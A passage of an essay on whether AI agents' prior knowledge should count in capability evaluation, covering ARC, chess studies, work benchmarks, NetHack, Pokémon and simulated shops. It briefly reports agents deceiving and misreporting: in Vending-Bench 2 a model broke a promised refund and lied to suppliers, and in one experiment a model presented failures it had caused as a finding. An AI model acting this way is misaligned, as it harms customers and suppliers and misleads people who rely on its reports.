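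This is a serious problem for the formula as a scoring rule, but less serious for the argument behind it. A sight-reading examiner doesn't need to know how many hours a musician has practised, only that the musician has never seen the piece. A tester can likewise exclude most of the relevant prior knowledge by choosing an unfamiliar task. Experience with ARC suggests that testers will have to keep finding new tasks.

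It is also hard to decide which prior knowledge to discount. Chollet would discount or control for knowledge about the world. He would not discount built-in strategies for learning, which he calls meta-learning priors, because they are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. But he concedes in a footnote that the line between the two is subjective, since knowledge also helps a system learn. For example, the experimenting agent's habit of changing one price at a time may have come from a textbook, but a tester who discounted it would be discounting part of the agent's ability to adapt.

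### Whose knowledge does a test assume?

Chollet agrees that every test of intelligence involves some prior knowledge. He appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. A learner can do well only by making assumptions that suit the problems it meets. He therefore wants testers to list the assumptions they make and to keep to core knowledge priors.

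This choice favours people, as Chollet openly acknowledges. He argues that intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. People are more specialised than they may think. They are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule of thumb. A test built around problems like finding the longest route would make people seem unintelligent.

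Counting prior knowledge can also be unfair in practice. A language model that receives an ARC puzzle as rows of digits may fail because it can't make out the shapes, even if it could have found the rule.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises a different objection, that ARC tests some reasoning but leaves out the large part of human reasoning that depends on language and concerns things nobody can see, such as categories and theories. It also notes that models trained on huge amounts of Python code bring a lot of memorised structure to ARC, which conflicts with the idea that ARC tests core knowledge.

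Chollet acknowledged some of these weaknesses in 2019. He wrote that researchers did not fully understand which priors are innate, and that nobody had yet established whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. Without such evidence, a low score on unfamiliar puzzles is a reason to doubt that an agent adapts well in general, but we can't use it to predict how the agent would handle an unfamiliar business.

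### How much do people rely on what they know?

The foundation says that models' reasoning depends on their knowledge of a domain and that people's reasoning does not. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) suggests that the difference is less sharp. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then changed the game's appearance to remove familiar cues, but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, without explaining the goal.

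| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Textures fill the empty space, hiding platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, and platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
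| All of these object cues masked | About 20 minutes | About 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With every object cue masked, players moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty, since players had at most 30 minutes and those who struggled most were presumably more likely to quit.

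To check whether the altered games were simply visually harder, Dubey and colleagues tested similar changes to a smaller game on a program that learns by trial and error and starts with almost no knowledge of the world. The program took about as long to learn the game whether or not they hid the meanings of objects, the objects themselves or the places where a player could walk and climb. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attributed to an assumption about visual similarity built into the network's design. For the other changes, at least, people seem to have slowed down because they could no longer use their prior knowledge.

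Chollet can accept all of this, since he thinks priors are what let people learn quickly. He could add that the most valuable cues in the experiment were very general. Dubey and colleagues found that the most important prior was that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the prior that things that look alike behave alike. Both are closer to core knowledge than to expertise in video games.

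But specific knowledge also mattered. Replacing keys, doors and spikes with plain blocks more than doubled the time people needed, even though they could still see where the objects were. People who seem to learn quickly in everyday settings may do so largely because they have seen keys and doors before. An adaptation score, for a person or a machine, therefore depends on which familiar things the tester leaves in.

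Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. An evaluator who had only watched people play games where the princess was the goal would have had no reason to expect them to do worse than a random program.

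## Why count prior knowledge?

People who count prior knowledge as part of an AI agent's capability think evaluators should treat agents the way employers treat workers. Most employers reward what people already know. A firm that needs its books done hires someone who knows accounting, even if another applicant would learn faster, and it doesn't value the work less because the accountant trained for years. The princess game differs from most workplaces because Dubey and colleagues built it so that what players already knew would mislead them.

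### What a chess master sees

The classic evidence that human skill rests on knowledge comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and found that good moves occurred to the masters straight away, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. The two groups did not differ much in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

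In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board. On average, the master then placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

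Chase and Simon's explanation is that everyone's short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps five, but a master's items are bigger. A master sees a king, a rook and three pawns as one familiar arrangement, which they call a chunk, while a beginner sees five separate pieces. Five chunks of four or five pieces make more than 20 pieces. Shuffling the pieces breaks up the chunks, so the master has to remember single pieces like everyone else.

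Another of their results bears on contamination. In a test with nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master recognised four of the games within a second. The master recalled 83% of the pieces in those four and 79% in the others. Recall depended on knowledge of patterns that recur in many games, and having seen a particular game before added almost nothing.

Three players is a very small sample, and later experiments found that strong players keep some advantage even on random boards, though a much smaller one. Still, the main result has held up well.

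The ARC Prize Foundation claims in *ARC-AGI-3* that human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". This is true if it means that people can make a start on almost any problem. Someone who learned the rules of chess this morning can work out that a move loses the queen. But de Groot's study is evidence against the stronger claim that people reason equally well with and without knowledge of a domain, because chess masters chose better moves than weaker players without searching more. The memory experiments can't settle this alone, since recalling a position isn't reasoning. If a tester could subtract a master's knowledge of chess, there would be little chess skill left to measure.

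The foundation's April 2026 view that models reason well only in domains they know also quickly became outdated. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a new model and reported a score of 99.9% on the foundation's own unfamiliar games.

### Tests made from paid work

Evaluators can measure deployable competence with tests built from work that people already pay for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly on computers, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about a day. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to use a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quotation that meets World Health Organization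 standards.

To grade a model's work, other experts in the occupation compare it with a human professional's, without labels, and pick the better one or call a tie. A single comparison takes over an hour. The grading isn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally included its own name in its work. Experts also disagree with each other on 29% of comparisons.

GDPval doesn't exclude prior knowledge. A model that knows the relevant standards can use them, and one that doesn't can search the web, which more than half of the tasks require anyway. The graders see only the quotation. This suits a customer, who doesn't care whether the supplier remembered the standard or looked it up, but it means a high score can't show how the model would do in a trade with little written guidance.

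*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) also uses paid work, but of a different kind. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already completed. They include product animations, architectural drawings, music and web games. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

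| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Usual output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphics |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The February figures come from *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison by the research group Epoch AI. Both tests count a tie with the human as a success. By mid-2026 the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, which was nearly twice the next model's. Some of the rise comes from a better harness, which gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

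### What the freelance projects add

The gap between the two tests in February 2026 was very large. Local context, meaning facts about one client or firm that no public text contains, doesn't explain it, because both tests supply all the information the task needs. Neither test involves talking to a client or requires the agent to know a company's policies or history.

Brand and Burnham point instead to the length of the freelance projects and to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. Length now looks like the weaker explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that take people longer, although they did do worse on longer tasks in GDPval. On the freelance projects, models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person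 hours.

Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the agents' failures to an inability to check their own work, especially when this means looking round a building or playing a game. In about 400 evaluations, they found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, with some deliverables in more than one category. One kind of failure was a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, although an agent that submits such a video presumably knows the difference between a second and a minute. In a later example from the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 had to turn a floor plan into a 3D model and produce pictures of the redesigned bathroom. Its picture looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, untextured shape.

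These results complicate the dispute because some abilities, such as seeing whether a wall is in the right place, are neither domain knowledge, like knowing retail margins, nor adaptation to unfamiliar rules. An evaluator who tries to divide every score between those two categories will assign perception and skill with software to one of them more or less arbitrarily.

Knowledge could still matter a great deal, even though the low automation rate shows that it isn't enough. For example, an architect who knows every building regulation but can't draw won't get much freelance work.

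### A tenth of general intelligence

Some researchers also count knowledge as part of intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure it, they adapt Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the catalogue of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. They divide cognition into ten components, each worth 10% of the total.

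General knowledge is one of the ten components. It covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, including questions such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, or what the Congress of Vienna was for. Another component, on-the-spot reasoning, covers problems that nobody can solve by habit alone. It includes working out unstated rules from feedback, which is close to what adaptation means here. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore give credit for both knowledge and reasoning, and report them separately.

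GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57% overall. It got nine of the ten points for general knowledge and seven of ten for on-the-spot reasoning. The mathematics and reading-and-writing components also draw heavily on what a model learned in training. GPT-5 earned 29 of 30 points on those two and general knowledge combined, and 28 of 70 on the other seven components.

The definition helps the accountant's case less than it may seem to, because the general knowledge it counts is what most educated adults know. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude "specialized economically valuable know-how" and add that the score doesn't directly predict automation. Someone could accept their definition and still think that knowledge of tax law belongs in a measure of accountants but not of intelligence.

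Critics have focused on the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing long-term memories. It gets nine points for these two components, the same as a system that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed, although being unable to retain anything new seems a much more basic defect. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise treats general intelligence as adequacy across many domains, since in people an extreme deficit in one usually causes serious impairment. GPT-5 actually did score zero on long-term memory storage, but because Hendrycks and colleagues added the ten scores, its points for knowledge made up for this. Multiplying the scores would have given a total of zero.

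### The same harm from either source

The argument for counting prior knowledge is simplest when the question is whether a model is dangerous. A model that remembers how to do something harmful can do the same damage as one that works it out.

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds generally concern what someone could do with the model or what it could do alone. OpenAI, for instance, judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. A score that discounted prior knowledge would be the wrong input for such a decision because it could make a model seem safe when its most harmful output was something it had read.

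But even here, evaluators need to know where a result came from. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra's exposure to old, published flaws might have raised its scores, so it also tested the model on flaws from the preceding three months. The model scored well below the perfect mark it had achieved on the established test, though still far above its predecessor. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit. But if exposure explains part of the drop, the established test overstated how well the model would do against new targets.

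The source of a capability also affects which safeguards will work. A developer can try to remove dangerous material from the training data, but this does little to limit a model that can work out the same information.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The main objection to the case from paid work is that much of what makes people good at their jobs isn't in any training text. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that besides scientific knowledge, there is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. In the simulated shop, a model that had read everything ever published about retailing might still not know that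 roadworks will close the street next week, or that one wholesaler always delivers late.

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi described another kind of unwritten knowledge, observing that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

Hayek and Polanyi are often cited together, but their points have different consequences for AI. The facts Hayek described are missing from training data, even though they are easy to state, because they concern one place and soon go out of date. Many of the skills Polanyi described are hard to state but the same everywhere, and a model may acquire them from examples of the results. Language models learned to write natural English this way, although nobody can list all its rules. Tacit skill therefore protects human workers less than local context does,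 at least where people leave a record of what they do.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied customer-support staff who received suggested replies from an AI system trained on the firm's past conversations. Productivity rose by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and less skilled workers. The researchers think this happened because the system had picked up the habits of the best staff and passed them on to everyone else.

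*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, connects unwritten knowledge to employment. It uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The first version of the paper found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The paper suggests that AI substitutes more readily for codified knowledge, the book learning that graduates bring to their first job, than for the tacit knowledge that comes with experience.

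If that is right, a model's prior knowledge is valuable enough to replace some paid work, but worth much less where experience counts. Economists dispute the finding, however. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 or the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom could have hit young workers in exposed occupations hardest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the pattern persists when they leave out technology firms. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the overall job market since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings could be correct, because young people in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

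The explanation is less certain than the finding. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen inferred tacit knowledge from age rather than measuring it. Firms may also find it easier to stop hiring graduates than to dismiss experienced staff, which would produce much the same pattern even if both groups had identical knowledge.

Tests of agents provide more direct evidence about context. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened some GDPval requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem or what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse on them and struggled in particular to work out the context.

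Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, went further and tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at jobs that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

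When Fable 5.1 designed a chart, it received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered graphic, while a staff designer made a clean one. The examples contained the local knowledge, but the model failed to pick it up. This is a failure of adaptation, and more reading before the run would not obviously have prevented it.

Such failures may not last. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra an experimental way to keep notes during long coding sessions and search its earlier work, which may partly substitute for the kind of memory GPT-5 lacked. With a similar tool, a shopkeeping agent could record that a wholesaler delivers late and order earlier next time, if it noticed the delay and recognized its importance.

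## How far does knowledge carry agents in familiar games and businesses?

Agents often fail to notice what matters or to act on it, even in games that people have documented exhaustively. One example is NetHack, released in 1987, in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon with more than 50 levels and carry it back out. Death is permanent and each new game generates a different dungeon, so nobody can win by memorising a route. But fan websites describe nearly everything that kills beginners, and language models have been trained on them.

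### Dying of rotten food

In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six games, of which NetHack was by far the hardest. They scored NetHack by how deep an agent got in the dungeon and how experienced its character became. Using records of human games, they converted both measures into the chance that a person who got that far would go on to win. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

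Paglieri and colleagues also quizzed seven models about the game. All seven recognised, at least in part, that eating rotten food is a bad idea, yet five ate it while playing. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing" gap.

The quiz may exaggerate the gap, because a question about rotten food draws attention to the danger. During play, a model had no such cue and had to connect the danger to the item it was about to eat. Most of the models also had to name an action without reasoning first, and they received only the last 16 observations.

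Newer models do much better. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single game on BALROG's public leaderboard is GPT-6 Astra's, at 20.61%. The paper's own experiment used the earlier GPT-5.6 and a harness that writes every observation and action to a log, which the agent can search with code. Each agent played the same dungeon five times. Its best score over the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and one agent reached 40.8%. In the first game, with no earlier games to look up, the log helped only a little. Both versions used the same model and began with the same prior knowledge of NetHack, so the difference came from how well they could use their experience in the dungeon.

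*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on September 21, 2026. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, using a harness it had written itself. The run was open-book, and the material available to the model included the game's source code. On the leaderboard, where the same model had no tools and saw only 16 observations, its best game had scored 20.61%. This comparison can't separate the effect of the source code from the effects of the harness and luck.

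Luck probably played a part. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, say that bots and AI agents have won only narrowly, with lucky dungeons and characters that suit beginners. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company that has a rival NetHack system to promote. But Astra did play a dwarven Valkyrie, which many players consider the easiest character. They also say that reading the source code is practically a rite of passage for serious players, so an open-book win is less unusual than it sounds.

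### Looking for tea in Pokémon

In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical games from the 1990s, the player trains creatures, wins eight badges and then defeats a series of champions. In 2025, three models played these games in public with different kinds of help. Kamradt's point about recall applies to all three.

| Model | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshots, some data from the game's memory, notes, a tool for walking to a chosen spot | Three badges in Anthropic's own test, in February |
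| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Map data from the game's memory, notes, extra copies of the model for planning routes and solving boulder puzzles | Finished Blue in May, after about 813 hours |
| GPT-5 | Data from the game's memory, a map of explored areas, notes | Finished Red in August, in 6,470 steps |

The harnesses differ too much for a fair ranking of the models. The comparison between GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, which needed 18,184 steps, is somewhat better because the same developer ran both, starting with o3.

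Claude did fairly well in battles, which the game describes in text, but it had trouble reading the small, coarse picture and tried to walk through walls. While lost in a cave called Mount Moon, it decided to let all its Pokémon faint, expecting the game to move it to the town on the far side. But the game returns a defeated player to the last healing centre they used. Fan guides explain this rule, so Claude had either not learned it or failed to recall it.

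Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the opposite problem, in which knowledge misled the agent. To enter one city in Pokémon Blue, the player must give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original, and Gemini spent many hours looking for it. For a second run, the developer told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This seems to have prevented several such mistakes. The second run took about 406 hours, half as long as the first, but the developer had also improved the harness, so the instruction can't account for all of the time saved.

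The tea example is awkward for both sides of the dispute. Gemini had detailed domain knowledge, most of it correct, and would probably have scored well on a Pokémon quiz. But it failed to identify which version of the game a given fact came from, and it was slow to abandon the fact when the game showed no sign of the tea. To predict its performance, an evaluator would need to know both how much domain knowledge it had and how readily it dropped a belief that wasn't working.

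Google's report also describes how Gemini focused narrowly on healing or escaping when its Pokémon were close to fainting. It sometimes stopped using its route planner, which it had used successfully for hours.

More recent results in other familiar games are similarly mixed. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models now win this card game more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting, but at most 20% of the time at the hardest. Only months earlier, they could barely win at all. The harder settings mostly make enemies stronger and resources scarcer, so a model needs much the same knowledge but can make fewer mistakes without losing. In a 141-hour Minecraft test, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system, but it spent several hours farming potatoes after an exploding monster blew it up, according to Tom's Hardware.

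Astra has also finished Portal, a 3D puzzle game, without a walkthrough. According to Notebookcheck, the harness paused the game whenever the model was reasoning. This is a reasonable way to test puzzle-solving, but it removes the need for quick reactions, which knowledge of the game couldn't have supplied.

### Checking for memorised games

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of six well-known games, includes two checks on whether memorised material explains models' scores. In the first, the researchers shuffled images from the opening level of Super Mario Bros. and asked models to put them in order, which should be easy for a model that has memorised the level. A few models did moderately well, but success at ordering the images did not correlate significantly with rank at playing the game.

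The second check uses Ace Attorney, a courtroom game whose dialogue is widely available online. Here, models that showed more signs of having memorised the text did tend to rank higher. When the researchers disguised the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason before answering, this correlation disappeared, and the rankings instead followed the judged quality of the models' reasoning. They did not check the other four games, which include Tetris and 2048, because those games have so many possible positions that a model is very unlikely to have seen the ones it faces.

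This is decent evidence that the models weren't simply reciting the games, at least once the text had been disguised, but it is little evidence about their use of domain knowledge. The Mario check deliberately didn't cover facts such as that a block with a question mark may contain a mushroom, since these don't help with ordering images. But they do help a player, and a model could play much better because of them without having memorised any screens.

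*FlashAdventure* (2025) compares knowledge and play more directly, using old browser adventure games. It asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about specific situations in the games. GPT-4o showed signs of prior exposure in three of ten questions and Claude in none, yet Claude played better. In one case, GPT-4o revealed knowledge of the game but failed to carry out the corresponding action. This shows that exposure isn't enough to make a good player, but two models and ten questions are too few to show how much it helps.

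### A simulated vending machine

Business simulations test a different sort of knowledge, because no walkthrough exists but the trade is familiar. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent searches the web for suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices, and directs an assistant that fills the machine and collects the cash. Each task is simple because Backlund and Petersson wanted to measure whether an agent could stay coherent over a long run.

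Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of goods on offer. For each product, a language model estimates the usual price, the usual daily sales and how strongly customers react to a higher price. Ordinary knowledge therefore helps an agent fairly directly. An agent that has learned from text what a can of cola normally costs will tend to agree with the model's estimate, because the model learned from similar text.

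The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, $2,218 over five runs, but finished its worst run with $476, less than it started with. The one person who tried the task made $844. This is a weak human baseline because the person played only once, for about five hours, and had no time to learn from mistakes.

In one failed run, Claude assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, and sent its assistant to stock goods that weren't there yet. It then decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude presumably knew that deliveries can arrive late in the day and that a machine's owner still owes rent after deciding to close. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up,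 so forgetting doesn't adequately explain them either.

Andon Labs has since made the task harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a full simulated year in which some suppliers are adversarial and deliveries can be late or fail. A supplier may quote an unreasonable price or promise one thing and deliver another, and customers may demand refunds. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, lists the length of a run as 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent can see only the latest part of this history, so it has to keep notes. The score is now the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

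| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $574 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1,473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |

Andon Labs published the first four figures in November 2025 and the last in February 2026. In place of a human score, it estimates that a good strategy would make $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in the year. Claude Opus 4.6 earned about an eighth of that.

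Spotting a bad quote, haggling and stocking drinks for hot weather all draw on ordinary business knowledge. An agent also has to keep track of deliveries and reorder before the vending machine runs empty, and doing this all year depends mainly on consistency. Andon Labs credits Gemini 3 Pro's success to a strength of each kind. It was very good at finding suppliers with low prices, and it used its tools as steadily at the end of the year as at the beginning. GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too readily. It paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks, and once paid a supplier that had gone out of business. With so much about shops in its training data, it could almost certainly have identified $2.40 as a terrible wholesale price for a can of soda if asked, but it did not apply that knowledge when buying.

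Some of the money came from dishonesty rather than knowledge or consistency. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it, and lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. A more honest agent with the same knowledge and consistency would have scored lower.

Scores also vary between runs, partly because the suppliers' emails are written by language models, whose replies differ each time. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard uses only five runs per model, so a small gap between models may mean very little. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of online shops, avoids the variation from suppliers by calculating their decisions with fixed rules.

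### A real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of work in the real world. For about a month in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, an office messaging service, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

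The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and charged $3 for a cola that staff could get free from a nearby fridge. It also gave Anthropic employees a discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up nearly all of its customers, Claude agreed and announced a plan to stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

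These don't look like gaps in Claude's knowledge of retailing. Its reply about the discounts shows that it could follow the argument, and any model of that generation could have explained why a shop shouldn't sell below cost. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. The free cola was local knowledge that Claude could get only in the office, but a customer had told it about the fridge and it still didn't change the price.

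In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which newer models with better tools largely stopped making weekly losses. It helped to make the agent follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before responding to a request. The procedure contained no new facts about retailing, so it probably worked by getting the agent to use what it already knew or could easily look up. Because the models and tools also changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the procedure.

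By August 2025, Andon Labs had placed seven such machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents make all the business decisions, though staff restock the machines for a fee.

### People without experience beat every model

The largest gap between people and agents comes from a simulation of online selling. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the operator of a store 2,000 yuan and a year to make it grow. The operator can list up to 50 products from a catalogue of 98,843 real products from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. When a customer orders an item, the store buys it from a supplier and has it shipped, so the store never holds stock. The agent can act twice a day.

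The expected number of orders for a product in any hour is:

λ = D × w × r × ℓ × (p / p_ref)^(−ε)

Here D is the real demand for the product on that day, w adjusts for the hour, r depends on the store's rating, and ℓ depends on how long the product has been listed. The last term compares the store's price p with a reference price, and ε is how sensitive customers are to price. If ε is 2, for example, charging 10% above the reference price cuts orders by about 17%. Returns, refunds and bad reviews appear only weeks later and lower the store's rating, which reduces demand for everything it sells.

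Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each with the minimal ReAct harness and with Hermes, which adds memory, planning and code. They also recruited three people who had never run an online store, and wrote a simple program that drops inactive products and replaces them using the daily market report.

| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Orders | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 217.6 | 9,442 | 35.3% |
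| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 51.3% |
| Simple program | 24.5 | 1,605 | 40.3% |

The best combination of model and harness earned only 27.3% as much as the people did, and six of the sixteen combinations did worse than the simple program. Yet these agents set margins reasonably well. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol started the year by pricing 50 products at 1.7 times cost or cost plus 6 yuan, whichever was higher, rounded up to a price ending in .9. An item that cost 20 yuan would sell for 34.9. This is very close to what the recalling agent does in the invented shop. It produced a healthy margin on each sale, but the people accepted a lower margin and sold several times as much.

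The people also changed what they sold. As their cash grew, they tried more expensive products, and they went back to cheaper ones when the cheaper ones did better. By December and January, the average product in their stores was in greater demand than 80% of the catalogue. The models adjusted their products less consistently, even though their prior knowledge almost certainly included the fact that hot-water bottles sell in winter.

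Several models became less and less active. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its store couldn't recover, and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 sessions. Qwen3.7-Max once mistook day 285 for the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left. Inactivity can't fully explain the models' poor results, because GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct was active almost throughout and made nearly as many tool calls as the people did, but ended with less than a fifth of their assets.

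Claude Opus 4.8 hurt its results in one run by cutting its range from 47 products to three, in the mistaken belief that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. That may well happen in some real shops, but in this simulation each product attracts its own customers. Claude had most of the year to notice that the remaining products weren't selling any better.

Three people are a small sample, and although they had never sold anything online, they presumably knew a lot about shopping in China. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that an agent is limited mainly by its knowledge of a trade. Changing the harness raised final assets by 53% on average without changing the models' training.

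### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Of these tests, only BALROG's quiz allows even a rough count. For each of five beginners' mistakes in NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues recorded whether a model knew to avoid the mistake and whether it avoided that mistake in play. Combining these two results gives the following totals for the seven models.

| Mistake | Models that made it | Of these, models that knew to avoid it |
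|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 5 | 5 |
| Overeating | 2 | 0 |
| Climbing the first staircase, which ends the game | 6 | 2 |
| Making a monster invisible | 1 | 1 |
| Praying to an angry god | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

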